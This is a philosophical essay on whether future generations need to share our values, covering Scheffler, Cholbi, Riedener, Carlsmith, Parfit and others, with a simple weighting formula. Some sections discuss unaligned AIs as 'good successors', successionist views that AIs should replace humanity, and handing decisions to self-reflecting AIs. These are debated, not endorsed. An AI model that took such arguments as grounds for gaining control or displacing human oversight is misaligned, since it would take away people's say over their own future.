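Scheffler's asteroid example is complicated by the deaths of people we love, so he turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which humans have become infertile and no child has been born for more than twenty-five years. Everyone alive can expect a normal life span, but nobody will come after them. In the novel, most people sink into apathy. They lose interest even in sex, and the government opens pornography shops in the hope of reviving it. Scheffler supposes that something like this would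 happen and that people would see less reason to do many of the things they now care about. He calls this the afterlife conjecture, where "afterlife" means only that others go on living after we die.

He considers whether people would only be worried about their own old age, with nobody to nurse them or bring them food. He then imagines robots that would look after the last generation, and still finds it incredible that people would be calm. He points out that everyone now alive will be dead fairly soon, and that world leaders do not treat this as a crisis. We seem to mind the absence of future strangers more than the death of everybody we know.

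We would also want humanity to actually have a future, not just to believe that it does. Suppose, he says, that a powerful being could make our lives matter to us again either by restoring humanity's future or by giving us a drug that made us falsely believe in it. We would not think these equally good. So we want something to be true of the world after our deaths, though we can enjoy only the belief that it will be.

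Scheffler takes reactions like these to reveal a "conservatism about value", unrelated to party politics. He finds "something approaching a conceptual connection" between valuing a thing and wanting it preserved. We would be puzzled by someone who claimed to value a friendship, a language or a garden but didn't care whether it lasted another hour. We can look after these things while we live, and we make wills, leave bequests and join traditions so that others will look after them after we die. Scheffler thinks that in valuing something we claim a say in the future and deny that the mere passage of time determines what matters.

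The philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose views Scheffler has since discussed with sympathy, stated this attitude more precisely. Someone who wanted only to maximize value would destroy a thing worth 5 whenever she could replace it with a thing worth 10. Cohen thought that sane people have some bias in favour of the valuable thing that already exists. A villager may want the old chapel to stand even though its proposed replacement would be better. People who think that only the outcome matters can allow for this by saying that she values that particular chapel, not chapels in general.

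### Beneficiaries, audiences and heirs

Like the asteroid, infertility removes future people altogether, so it can't show whether we want them to share our values or only to exist and live well. Suppose instead that fertility returns, but everyone knows that the new generation will grow up to care about different things than their parents did. Only some of the parents' projects would recover immediately.

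Cancer research is Scheffler's main example of a project that would lose its point without a future. It would regain its point as soon as there were future people, whatever they valued, because the researchers want people to recover from cancer. The same is true of making buildings safer in earthquakes. A novelist's work would regain its point less fully. She needs readers who can follow her story and be moved by it, though they could read novels only occasionally and care mainly about something else. Only the choirmaster who wants his choir to carry on in the same spirit needs successors who care about what he cares about.

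Scheffler notes that the end of humanity would defeat such projects in different ways, by putting a goal out of reach, removing an audience or breaking off a tradition. The projects also require different things from later people. The choirmaster needs heirs, the novelist needs an audience, and the cancer researcher needs only beneficiaries. The infertility example is most persuasive for cancer research, but an argument that begins there can't establish that we need heirs.

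Scheffler has a better argument for heirs who share our values. He says that being committed to the persistence of our values is part of what makes them ours. A man who expected to stop caring about honesty by Friday, and did not mind, would hardly value honesty now. But this describes a person's attitude to his own later self, and it explains how values keep a life steady over time. The man may be determined to remain honest until he dies but have no view about the values of people in 2400. He probably hopes that they will be honest too, since he doesn't want anyone to cheat them. That hope is for their welfare, and reliable machines that made cheating impossible would satisfy it.

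In a footnote, Scheffler raises and rejects the suggestion that what matters to us is only the survival of people who share our values and seek to continue our traditions. If that were so, a non-human species with our values might do as well as our own, and human beings without our values "would not help". He thinks people generally hope that their successors will hold the values they themselves consider most important, but also want humanity to survive even though they know its values will change, partly in ways they wouldn't welcome. In a later reply to his critics, he allowed that things might be different if we expected our successors to be thoroughly and irredeemably depraved. His position therefore resembles a moderate λ combined with a separate wish that human beings continue to exist, for which the formula has no term.

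Shiffrin gives a different account of what we want preserved. According to *Shiffrin, Seana Valentine*, the 2014 summary of her reply, she thinks that some valuable things ought to end, including our own lives, and that losing particular values to later ones can be hard without being dispiriting. On her view, the asteroid would be terrible because valuable things would end for no reason, or for a bad one, and because the whole practice of valuing and acting on reasons would end with them. If this is what we care about, we need descendants who value something and have reasons for it. The competitive singers meet this condition, and perhaps the data-lovers do too, though nearly everyone ranks them last.

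### Cholbi's doubts

Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, accepts that we have reason to hope for humanity's survival but doubts that this hope depends on the conservatism that Scheffler describes. He takes Scheffler to be claiming that to value a thing is to want to help preserve it, and he offers childhood as a counterexample. Childhood may be a valuable stage of life, but it would be misguided to want to remain a child forever. A person can also understand Scheffler's claim and still sincerely dispute it, which is a problem for a supposed conceptual truth.

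Cholbi finds the reverse claim more secure, that people who want to preserve something see value in it. It is hard to understand why a man would want to preserve an old bridge if he saw no value in it, either in itself or for anything else. But this claim does not imply that a person who values honesty wants anyone to be honest in 2400.

Scheffler has a reply, since he claims only "something approaching" a conceptual connection between valuing and preserving, and he allows for special cases. Childhood may not even be a special case. A father who values his daughter's childhood wants her to grow up, but he may also want there to be childhoods in every later century. He wants to preserve a kind of thing, through new examples of it. This restores the link between valuing and preserving, but it also makes the link less useful as an argument for heirs who share our values. The father wants children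 to have happy childhoods, and this wish can be fulfilled even if neither the children nor anyone else values childhood as he does.

Cholbi makes a similar point about traditions. Someone who thinks that only experiences have value, and that we should bring about as much value as possible, can support a tradition because of what it produces. For her, preserving something "amounts to no more than promoting" it. On this view, the value of a village's tradition of rescuing sailors lies in the sailors rescued, and a coastguard with better boats could replace it without loss. Scheffler thinks that a tradition also matters for the bond it creates between past, present and future people. A villager who feels that bond may regret the coastguard's success, which is evidence of a λ above 0, but a villager who doesn't feel it isn't confused about what valuing means.

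How much people care whether their descendants share their values may depend on temperament. Cholbi borrows a distinction from the philosopher Galen Strawson between people who experience their lives as a story and people who have little sense that the self they are now was there in the distant past or will be there later. On Cholbi's reading, Scheffler writes for people of the first sort, whose stories would lack a satisfying conclusion without someone to carry on their values. Cholbi finds their hope "strangely egoistic". People of the second sort have no such story to complete, but they may still hope that humanity survives because the world will be better if it does.

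Cholbi also describes a case in which the environment is deteriorating, and we could ensure the existence of later generations who would sustain our values but have lives barely worth living. He thinks few people would want those generations to exist no matter how they lived. Someone whose wish for heirs depends on how they would live is weighing their allegiance against their misery, so her λ can't be so high that no amount of misery matters.

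### Values descended from ours

Cholbi summarizes Scheffler as saying that we hope later generations will preserve our values, "or perhaps" other values that are at least causal descendants of ours. Scheffler himself doesn't spell out this second possibility, which would make drift much easier to accept. People who hold descended values have taken over something from us, as French speakers have from Latin speakers, even though a Roman could not understand French.

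Suppose the capable strangers' values descend from ours and the allowance gives them half credit, so that H is 5 instead of 0. The strangers now score 80 + 5λ and the faithful heirs 40 + 10λ. They tie at λ = 8, twice the earlier figure, so a person must care a great deal about exact agreement to prefer the heirs.

The weakness is that nearly any values our descendants hold will descend from ours, because we bring up their ancestors. The love of data could descend from the love of knowledge. A cult that tortured musicians might descend from the love of music, through a dispute about how music should be played. Few of us would think the cult even partly good because of its history. If the history is to count, it has to be of the right kind, most obviously one in which people changed their values for reasons we could at least understand. Shiffrin's concern about things that end for bad reasons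 suggests a similar condition. This condition requires more than causal descent, and someone who accepts it is judging how our descendants came by their values as well as what those values are.

### How far attachment reaches

Scheffler says that valuing reaches into the future, but he does not claim that it reaches indefinitely far. He recalls the boy in the film *Annie Hall* who won't do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. We find this funny, but the boy might have a point if the end were due shortly after his death. Scheffler suspects that we don't know how to fit billions of years into our ordinary judgments about what matters.

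Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, gives a reason why attachment might weaken over such periods, although he is discussing how much we should do for far-future people, not replying to Scheffler. He assumes that life in a million years will be radically unlike ours. People might sense magnetic fields and enjoy "schmusic", performances in which magnets of different sizes move around them in patterns. We could not appreciate schmusic because we lack the sense, and we would probably respond with bewildered amusement. Working for such a future in order to promote schmusic would be inauthentic, rather like praising a soup's flavour after losing one's sense of taste to illness.

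Riedener thinks it does not help to say that schmusic is a form of art and that we care about art. Someone who finds Schönberg's music unnerving but promotes it zealously because she loves Frida Kahlo's paintings seems to miss what is good about Schönberg. We also can't name schmusic in advance, since we don't know what the actual goods will be. We can only care that future people live well, whatever that turns out to involve. Riedener allows that this concern gives us some reason to act, but thinks it is thin compared with our concern for a stranger whose friendships and ambitions resemble our own.

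Riedener's argument doesn't apply to every future. He says that if pleasure were the only good, we could care authentically about pleasure in the far future, and that if people then had friendships and virtues like ours, we could care authentically about those. So we can be attached to the future as long as its goods remain recognizable to us. This gives some support to the wish for heirs, because people who share our values are more likely to have goods that we can appreciate. But on Riedener's view, our concern is authentic because the goods are familiar, and people could have familiar goods without sharing our values. We could care authentically about two friends in the year 1,002,026 who consoled each other over a lost sailing race, even if they thought our music absurd.

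Riedener also assumes that what is good for people does not depend entirely on their attitudes or ours, so for him schmusic really is good and the problem is that we can't appreciate it. An anti-realist who judges by present values has a different problem. She doesn't care about schmusic for its own sake, so it adds nothing to O unless she also cares about people's enjoyment or about their getting what they value.

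Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, argues that our attachment to humanity, not our contributions to its well-being, justifies our concern for its future. Much then depends on the kind of attachment. A member of a political party is attached to it for its aims, and may leave if it abandons them. A father usually stays attached to his daughter even if she converts to another religion, moves abroad and brings up his grandchildren in a language he can't speak. He may be sorry that she no longer shares his faith and still want her to live well by her own standards.

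## The view that descendants' own values deserve weight

A father whose daughter has converted to a faith he doesn't share may still hope that she lives well by her own standards, and he would think it bad if the police closed her church. One of his values is about her values. Many people have values like this. They want adults to run their own lives, and they are glad when a friend succeeds at something they find boring. By such values, a future can be good partly because our descendants achieve what matters to them, even if it doesn't matter to us.

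Present values are still the standard here. Unlike a defender of the satisfaction interpretation, the father has this wish alongside many others, and it counts because he has it. Strictly speaking, the fulfilment of our descendants' aims therefore belongs in O. But what it favours changes whenever the descendants change, so it is clearer to give it a term of its own:

U(f) = O(f) + λH(f) + μD(f)

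D measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how far people in the future achieve their own aims, and μ (mu) is the weight that present values put on D.

Suppose the data-lovers reach O = 10 and H = 0, but have nearly all the archives they want, so that D = 90. The faithful heirs have O = 40 and H = 10, and because they want exactly what we want, their D is also 40. If λ is 0, the two futures tie at μ = 0.6, where both score 64. Someone with that μ cares more than half as much, point for point, about strangers' archives as about everything else she values. Few people would give the archives that much weight, but a smaller μ can still affect the comparison. If the capable strangers also have D = 90, they tie with the faithful heirs at λ = 4 + 5μ, so a μ of 0.2 raises the λ at which they tie from 4 to 5.

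### Neighbours who love paperclips

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith tries to explain what this concern for other people's aims involves. Clippy is a nickname for an imagined machine that turns the universe into paperclips. Carlsmith points out that a total utilitarian with enough power would also have a reason to kill everyone, because human bodies are an inefficient way to turn matter into pleasure. If people differed from Clippy only in what they wanted to fill the universe with, they would be just as dangerous to anyone in the way. He thinks most people also have what he calls niceness, which means they give others' preferences some intrinsic weight. To a nice person, the fact that aliens don't want to die is itself a reason not to kill them.

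Preference utilitarians give weight only to preferences. Carlsmith understands why this attracts anti-realists who feel uneasy about imposing their own arbitrary will on the world, since a compromise among everyone's wills may seem less arbitrary. He rejects the view because of what it implies about merely possible people, paperclip-makers and sadists. But he thinks some writers on AI have overreacted and give no weight to the preferences of anyone whose aims they find pointless.

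Carlsmith's main example is a sect of humans who love paperclips. They are kind, obey the law, and spend their spare money on paperclips. Their neighbours listen to noise music, collect stamps or watch bad television. A liberal society has no objection to any of them. Carlsmith also imagines a planet of peaceful paperclip-makers who neither suffer nor enjoy themselves much. He thinks a visitor with the power to take over their factories and make something more fun should mostly leave them alone too.

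Suppose the sect's members come to own most of the economy through honest work and fair trade, and will eventually turn nearly all the galaxies within reach into paperclips. Everyone else keeps a secure and very large garden. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste. But he also thinks it would be bad in a different way from a massacre, and would not justify the violence that people may use against murderers.

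So tolerance limits what we may do to stop a future, but it doesn't make that future good. A woman may respect her neighbour's right to collect paperclips and still think his collection worthless, in which case her μ for him is zero. She could test this by imagining that a flood is about to ruin his warehouse while he is travelling, that he will never learn of it, and that she can save the paperclips by pressing a button. If she would press it for his sake, she cares about his aims as well as his rights and feelings. Carlsmith would press it, since he wants us to help others "on their own terms" when we give up little by doing so. Willingness to do such small favours is good evidence that μ is above zero, but not that it is large.

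### Which successors to be glad of

We have to live with our neighbours, but it is less obvious that we should make room for people or machines that don't exist yet. In 2018 Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people want, asked which AIs would be good successors even if they pursued aims of their own.

He appeals to the golden rule. He wants to relieve the suffering of people who can do little for him in return, largely because he would have wanted their help if he had been in their position. He feels something similar about aliens, and an AI with its own aims might be in much the same position as an alien civilization. We would have all the power over it only because we got here first.

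Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an AI that does what we want and a 10% chance of extinction. If we score success at 100 and extinction at 0, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor must produce a future worth at least 90. If extinction would leave the stars to another civilization whose use of them we valued at 50, the gamble would be worth 95, and the standard would rise to 95.

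Christiano thought that some AIs would meet it, but he had no confidence in AIs generally. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports his observation that many people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants. He suspected that they were thinking of children, and argued that it would be just as accurate to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxies in pursuit of something like profit. The post argues that picturing a paperclip machine makes people too pessimistic, and cites a Twitter poll as evidence that many people have this picture in mind when they call such futures worthless. None of these pictures can settle the matter. Christiano guessed that the AIs' own flourishing would recover about a quarter of the value we would lose by failing to make them do what we want, but he said that with more thought the figure might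 fall to zero or rise above 90%.

Christiano also warned that people may confuse concern for a being's welfare with approval of its aims. A nurse can insist that a fascist get proper pain relief without hoping that his party wins the election. In the same way, someone could care about whether conscious machines suffer, and count their suffering in O, while her μ for their projects was zero. Christiano feared that companies would soon build machines that were very good at seeming sympathetic, and that anyone who questioned the machines' aims would look like a monster.

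The golden rule has a further problem when we are choosing between possible successors. If we imagine ourselves as the data-lovers, we want the present generation to make way for data-lovers, but if we imagine ourselves as people who love music, we want it to make way for them instead. The rule supports both choices, and we can make only one. It is more useful once we know who is coming, because it then gives us a reason to leave them what they will want.

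Christiano offers a stranger argument that avoids this difficulty. Suppose many civilizations each face a 10% risk of extinction if they insist on successors who do exactly as they wish. Each could instead simulate the history of another civilization and hand over its world to the simulated people. If all of them did this, each would lose its own home and receive another, and none would run the risk. A selfish civilization could keep its home and accept a second one, so each would first have to test whether the people it was simulating would be equally generous. Christiano admits that the plan is wildly impractical. Because it is a bargain, even a civilization that cared nothing for others' aims could join it. One reader asked him whether the golden rule was one of his values or a strategy, since someone who both cared about aliens and bargained with them might count the same consideration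 twice.

### Mind children

Hanson thinks the important fact about later minds is that they descend from us. The subtitle of his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) is a call to free our artificial descendants to adapt to new worlds and "choose what they will become". He begins by complaining that people held back nuclear energy, genetic engineering and new kinds of financial assets out of hesitation and fear. Without those restraints, he thinks, there would have been a few more accidents but a better world overall, with flying cars. He regards much of the fear of AI as another fear of change.

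In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases a conversation in which Katja Grace told Hanson it would be bad if, in the long run, most resources went to value systems that produced nothing she thought good. Hanson answered that values have changed a great deal through human history and that we should expect more change. This is a fair reply to someone who fears new values in machines but not in great-grandchildren. It doesn't answer Grace, who can say that she would regret both. Past changes in values don't make further change good, just as a long history of disease is no reason to welcome more of it.

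If Hanson is right about descent, it could still raise μ, because people usually care more about their own children's projects than about those of strangers. Readers of his blog Overcoming Bias doubted that the relationship holds. One thought it very unlikely that advanced AIs would count as descendants rather than predators, parasites or enemies. Another asked how people would feel if a single family from a different culture were to be the ancestors of everyone on earth. Nearly all of us would have no descendants in that future, or in one where the only heirs were machines that a few companies built.

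Successionists think it would be good for superior AIs to replace humanity, but loyalty can also count against this. If Anyone Builds It's *Why don't you care about the values of any entities* quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who finds it "kind of arrogant" to think that the human form should last for ever. But people can want their own families to survive without thinking that the human form is the best. In *Why I am not a successionist*, the writer prefers their own relatives to randomly chosen people with similar traits, and wouldn't sterilize or kill them to make way for smarter, kinder and happier people. Most people treat those they love this way, and a successionist who asks for a ranking by merit has misunderstood the attachment.

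The same writer accepts gradual change if each generation comes from the one before and endorses it. This condition protects each generation's say over its children, but it doesn't limit how far values can move over many generations. Suppose values lie on a line from 0 to 100, and every generation approves of children who move by one step but would be horrified by a move of thirty. If each generation moves one step in the same direction, nobody will have objected to anything after a hundred generations, yet the first generation would be horrified by the last.

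### Great on its own terms

Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk, thinks that if advanced AI gives people the power to shape the whole future, they should try to make that future great on its own terms, without locking in the moral opinions of any group, or even of humanity today. He asks us to imagine that the Romans had locked in their morals two thousand years ago.

The Roman example is persuasive because hardly anyone would want to live under Roman rules about slaves. But, as with the landowner of 1700, the verdict depends on whose values we use. A frozen Rome might be splendid by its own citizens' standards, so "great on its own terms" doesn't explain what would be wrong with it. The argument that we should let our values give way because we benefited when our ancestors' values did has a similar weakness. People nearly always approve of the change that gave them their values, and if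 history had gone differently, other people would approve of that instead.

On a more charitable reading, Soares asks those with the power not to favour their own opinions over other people's, or over the opinions people would reach if they understood more. One critic of his proposal objected that no procedure for letting values develop is neutral, because many would have terrible results and we rely on the values we already have to pick a good one. A defender replied that Soares wanted fairness among human beings, not neutrality between human beings and termites. If so, he and his critic disagree less than it seemed, since both start from human values and fairness is one of them.

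It is hard to explain why fairness should apply only to human beings, though. Yudkowsky once proposed that a powerful AI should do what everyone now alive, not just its programmers, would want if they were wiser and better informed. Carlsmith argues that the reasons for including all of humanity also apply to thinking machines that already share the world with us, even if their values differ from ours. If we exclude them because their influence would make the future worse by our standards, we have the same reason to exclude many human beings.

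Some people draw a simpler lesson from anti-realism, that we should let values drift because none are objectively better than others. The usual objection is that this advice treats all values as equal. An anti-realist denies that any independent standard ranks kindness above cruelty, but she also denies that one ranks them as equal. She can judge them only by her own standard, which ranks kindness far above cruelty. So she may campaign for kindness, teach it to her children and try to stop cruel people from gaining power. A critic who says she has no right to do so is also making a moral claim, which depends on somebody's values just as her own claims do.

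Stepping back wouldn't keep her from taking sides, either. Other people, accident and natural selection would then shape the future's values without her. The last two have given us parasitic wasps and smallpox as well as friendship. But her own values may forbid some ways of promoting them. For example, someone who cares about other people's autonomy won't drug them into agreeing with her.

### C. S. Lewis and the conditioners

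C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, thought that shaping later people's values without believing in moral truth was a kind of tyranny. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argued that what we call humanity's power over nature is always the power of some people over others, and that much of it is the power of earlier generations over later ones. He imagined a generation that learns to control human nature itself, through eugenics and scientific education, and can give its descendants whatever values it likes. He called the few people in charge the conditioners. Everyone born afterwards would be weaker than we are, even with wonderful machines, because the conditioners would already have decided how they would use those machines.

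Parents and teachers have always tried to pass on their values, but Lewis thought they were obeying a moral law that bound them too. He compared them to old birds teaching young birds to fly. The conditioners, who regard values as mere natural facts, would be more like poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. A Roman father who believes it is noble to die for one's country and tells his son so is sharing what he takes to be a truth. If he only thinks it useful for young men to believe it, he is conditioning the boy.

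Carlsmith, in *On the abolition of man*, replies that this gives us no reason to think moral truths exist, and at most a reason to be afraid if they don't. Lewis also said almost nothing about what people should do in that case. His charge of tyranny would apply to far more people than the conditioners. Any father who teaches his daughter to share her toys is shaping her will to fit his own. He can't simply defer to her values, because a small child has no settled values yet. If every such influence were tyranny, an anti-realist who hated tyranny would have to give up being a parent, a teacher or even a friend.

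Carlsmith thinks Lewis confused changing a person with deciding who will exist. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about paperclips. You divert it to another button, which creates Bob, who loves joy and is glad to be alive. You haven't altered Alice's brain, and nobody can complain that you overrode their wishes. Parfit showed that we nearly always influence distant generations in this way, since different choices now lead to different people being born.

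Suppose you are about to give somebody a machine that makes either joy or paperclips, and you choose Bob because you know what he would do with it. Lewis might say that Bob is still a puppet. Carlsmith replies that Bob thinks the choice over, does what he prefers, and could make paperclips if he wanted to. Every choice has causes. If you learned today that a powerful being had created you because you would have exactly your present goals, you would be as free to leave your job as you were yesterday. Likewise, Bob doesn't lose any freedom when you use yours to choose him.

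This is convincing about Bob, but it doesn't remove every worry in Lewis's picture. Carlsmith mentions a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. The copies are as free as Bob, nobody has brainwashed them, and they get what they want, so D is high. Giving weight to descendants' own values can't explain what is wrong here, and may even count in the dictator's favour. Someone who finds this future horrible must also care about something else, such as variety, or the chance for later people to turn out in ways nobody planned.

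For people who already exist, Carlsmith thinks it matters how they are influenced, including whether they consent, understand what they are agreeing to, and can refuse. He is happy for others to try to change his mind with thought experiments, but would be very unhappy if they did it by adjusting his neurons. None of this depends on moral truth, so even a realist who knew the true values would be wrong to forcibly rewire people until they agreed.

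### Trivial, engineered and cruel aims

Descendants' aims may strike us as trivial because we don't understand them. In a discussion of Christiano's question, one participant doubted that his descendants' aims in a million years would seem any less ridiculous to him than paperclips. Another replied that a caveman who saw us living without hunting, campfires or caves might conclude that we had lost everything that mattered. But we have better shelter than he had, and we still eat together. Likewise, descendants with baffling hobbies may be pursuing friendship or beauty in a new form, in which case their success already adds to O. If they are pursuing nothing that we would recognize even after a full explanation, their success counts only through μ, so it will matter little to a person with a small μ.

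Engineered desires are harder to deal with. If only fulfilled wishes counted, we could do very well by raising people who want only a view of gravel. This problem remains whether we measure the share of wishes fulfilled or the number. D measures the share of their aims that people achieve, so somebody with 10 modest wishes, all fulfilled, scores 100%, while somebody with 100 wishes, 70 of them fulfilled, scores 70%. If we count fulfilled wishes instead, the second person scores higher, 70 to 10, but an engineer could then design people with a billion tiny wishes, each for one more piece of gravel, who would score higher than everyone else.

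A better answer is to give weight to people's aims without treating that as a reason to create people whose aims are easy to fulfil. Parents already think like this. A daughter's wish to be a dancer gives her parents a reason to help her, but parents don't hope for a child with no ambitions so that she will never be disappointed. However, if we gave weight only to the aims of people who will exist whatever we do, hardly anyone in 2400 would count, because, as Parfit pointed out, our choices affect who gets born. It seems more workable to use O, and λ if it is above zero, to choose between descendants with different values, and to add μ when we ask how well a given group of descendants should fare. A judge who does this will not prefer the gravel-lovers to people with richer lives, but if gravel-lovers will exist anyway, she will treat their love of gravel as a reason to leave them some. She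 will also have little use for μ in comparing the faithful heirs with the data-lovers, the comparison that seemed to need it most.

Cruel aims don't deserve even a small positive weight. If descendants enjoy torturing animals, most of us would think their success made the future worse, even if the animals' pain were already counted in O. So μ has to depend on what descendants want, as judged by our own values. Carlsmith accepts this. He would tolerate peaceful machines that make paperclips in their gardens, but not sadists who use their gardens as torture chambers, or people who demand the right to own slaves. He admits that drawing these lines requires specifically human values and that liberalism is not neutral.

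He is also more willing than most to give some weight to the aims of beings that feel nothing, partly because our idea of consciousness may not survive closer study. Aliens with a different idea might examine our brains and conclude that we lacked whatever they considered essential. Someone who cares about other people's aims only because failure makes them miserable will disagree, and can set μ to zero for beings that feel nothing.

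Even a future that passes all these tests may be bleak, as Carlsmith admits. Property could be safe and elections honest in a world where love, joy and beauty had disappeared because nobody wanted them any more.

### Handing decisions to machines that reflect

If we doubt that our values will last, or that they deserve to, we might ask something wiser than us to choose for us. In June 2026 Forethought published a proposal by the writer Bentham's Bulldog to hand decisions over to AIs that revise their values by reflection. He gives several replies to the worry that AIs pursuing the good would create a future alien to human values. These replies rely on the idea of objective value, so an anti-realist has to ask how much of them still holds without it.

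One reply is that the future will probably be far from ideal anyway, so a handover only has to beat the alternative. An anti-realist can accept this. If the ideal future is worth 100 by present values and she expects the default future to be worth 30, a handover worth 40 is an improvement. But she can't share the realist's main reason for expecting a handover to be better, which is the hope that clever machines will discover what is good. Long reflection may only refine the values a machine starts with, even if all it values is paperclips.

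Bentham's Bulldog also points out that human values will shift dramatically over long periods in any case, so alien values are not a drawback specific to the handover. That is a good answer to people who assume that the future would otherwise keep our values. But it doesn't make the alien values good, and a shift over ten thousand years gives people time to notice that something is going wrong. Christiano similarly favoured AIs that do what we want because they would let us keep our options open while we thought.

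His idea of a deal is the one least weakened if there are no moral facts. Current values would govern the region of space around us, while distant regions would be used to produce as much value as possible. An anti-realist can regard this as a bargain between people who care about different things. Suppose a woman divides 100 points among the things she cares about, giving 80 to what happens near home, such as the fate of the valley, the opera and her family's descendants, and 20 to the rest of the universe. If she keeps control of the neighbourhood, the deal puts at most 20 points at risk. Her utilitarian friend, who cares equally about happiness everywhere, gets nearly everything he wants, because nearly all of space is distant. They would still have to agree on what the machines should produce in the distant regions, since without moral facts "maximal value" would have no meaning independent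 of what somebody values.

His remaining reply is that, on many philosophical views, what is objectively valuable is what we would want if we were ideally reflective. An anti-realist can accept this without the word "objectively", since she may care about what she would want if she knew more and thought more clearly. But then the machines should work out where *her* reflection, or ours, would lead, rather than follow their own. Different ways of reflecting can also lead to different conclusions, and she would have to use her present values to choose a way. She might do better to ask the machines for advice. If they told her that she would stop caring about wild valleys after a century of thought, she could ask for the reasons and see whether they moved her.

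## Whether shared values matter when the outcome is the same

Most of the futures compared so far differ both in what people care about and in what they achieve, so a preference between them could be due to either difference. To find out whether we care about shared values for their own sake, we need to compare two futures that differ only in whether our descendants share our values.

Imagine two countries in 2400 with equally healthy people, equally good orchestras and equally advanced science. In one country, the devotees care about health, music and knowledge much as we do. In the other, the rivals have different motives. Rich families build hospitals to outshine each other, violinists practise for medals, physicists work for prizes, and everyone else keeps the institutions going because their parents did. O is 80 in both countries, but H is 10 for the devotees and 0 for the rivals.

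Anyone who thinks that only the outcome matters has to call the two futures equally good, and should choose the rivals if they cured one more patient. A pessimist about value drift expects the rivals to let their hospitals decay, but in the example they don't. If he still prefers the devotees, he cares about more than outcomes.

People who think that being valued is part of the good may reject the example. Friendship is a valuer-dependent good, and a rival who visits a sick neighbour to be seen visiting isn't being a friend. On this view, the rivals could not have scored 80. Followers of Hurka can accept the equal scores and still prefer the devotees, because they think loving good things is good in itself.

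The rivals mostly don't get what they want, which matters to anyone who gives weight to descendants' own aims. If ten families compete to have the finest hospital, nine are disappointed, although patients recover in all ten. Suppose D, the measure of how far descendants achieve their aims, is 80 for the devotees and 10 for the rivals. If its weight μ is 0.2, the devotees are ahead by 0.2 × 70 = 14 points, even for a judge who doesn't care whether anyone shares her values.

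A judge may also mark down the status-seekers for their vanity. A fairer comparison replaces them with keepers, who heal, play and study to honour their ancestors, and who care about this as deeply as we care about health. If the judge then no longer prefers the devotees, she had favoured them for their sincerity rather than because they shared her values.

### Three reasons for preferring the devotees

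A judge may prefer the devotees even to the keepers for three reasons. The devotees' future may be safer, because the keepers will maintain hospitals only while hospitals seem the right way to honour the dead, and a later generation may prefer tombs. The devotees' goods may be better in ways that the equal scores don't capture, as when a nurse's concern comforts a patient. Or the judge may be glad that people in 2400 care about what she cares about. Her λ is above zero only if she has this last reason.

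She can separate the reasons by changing the example in steps. Suppose that at first she would choose the keepers only if their O were at least 12 points higher. She then imagines that both histories are over and that she has read them in full without finding a decline in either. Safety no longer affects her choice, and the lead she requires falls to 7 points. If the keepers also enjoy their concerts, love their friends and feel for their patients, it falls to 4. These keepers share some of her values, so their H is perhaps 2 and the gap is 8. Her λ is 4/8 = 0.5, far below the 4 at which she would be undecided between the faithful heirs and the capable strangers.

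Few people could name such prices with confidence, and thinking about imaginary countries is an odd way to find out what one feels. Changes in values within a single life are more familiar, since nearly everyone has lost some of the values they once held.

### Ideals that may fade

Parfit (1973) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise not to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them, and asks her to let him revoke the document.

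Someone to whom we have made a promise can normally release us from it. Similarly, a general who orders an attack and tells his troops to ignore any later order can still call the attack off. There are exceptions when something clouds a person's judgement, as when a smoker who has made us promise to withhold cigarettes begs for one. The husband's judgement is clear, so this exception doesn't apply to him. Parfit thinks the wife can still regard herself as bound if she believes that she made her promise to the young man and that the cynical landowner is only his later self.

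The example also separates wanting our values to last from wanting what we value to come about. Once the young man has signed, and if he trusts his wife, he can expect the peasants to get the land whether or not he remains a socialist. If he cared only about the peasants, he would then have no reason to worry about losing his ideals. His plea suggests that he would mind losing them, although he may only be choosing words that will stop her from relenting. A better test would be whether, with the land safe, he still gave up an evening a week to reading that kept him a socialist but benefited nobody else.

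Even if he did, his attitude would not carry over neatly to descendants, because he thinks he will cease to exist if he loses his ideals. A woman does not cease to exist because her great-grandchildren abandon socialism. So people who dread losing their own values may be dreading a kind of death, and their dread is weak evidence that they have a high λ for the year 2400. The comparison works better for someone who identifies with a people or a church and sees its history as one long life. Parfit compares a person's successive selves to the successive nations in a country's history, such as Anglo-Saxon and Medieval England.

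The Russian's right to bind his later self applies even less well to descendants. The landowner was at least once the man who signed. Parfit allows that it may make sense to inherit our parents' commitments, but he says most of us think our children are not bound by ours. A founder who forbids her descendants ever to sell a forest is binding people who promised nothing. If she is entitled to do so, it must be for some other reason, such as the forest's benefits to everyone else.

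### Foreseeing values one rejects

In a passage of *The Possibility of Altruism* that Parfit quotes, Thomas Nagel considers a man who now values sex, spontaneity, risk and strong emotions, but believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. Nagel sees two ways the man might respond. He may be so convinced that his future values are worthless that he gives them no weight. Or he may treat both sets of values as preferences, under the principle "Live in the life-style of your choice", in which case he should keep a path to respectability open. Parfit adds that the man would then have to think twice about signing petitions that might embarrass him in middle age.

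Parfit denies that we can treat our ideals as mere preferences. A man who believes that his future ideals are contemptible can't rationally give them the same weight as those he believes justified. This holds even though he may grow wiser, because if he can predict a particular change of mind and thinks the later view will be better justified, he has in effect already changed his mind.

A sceptic might ask why the man should think himself more likely to be right now than in twenty years. Parfit replies that he could equally doubt that he is more likely to be right than other people are. If the doubt is justified, he should give weight to the values of every well-informed and rational person, and if it is not, he may rely on the values he holds now. Either way, it does not matter whether a value is one he holds at another time in his own life.

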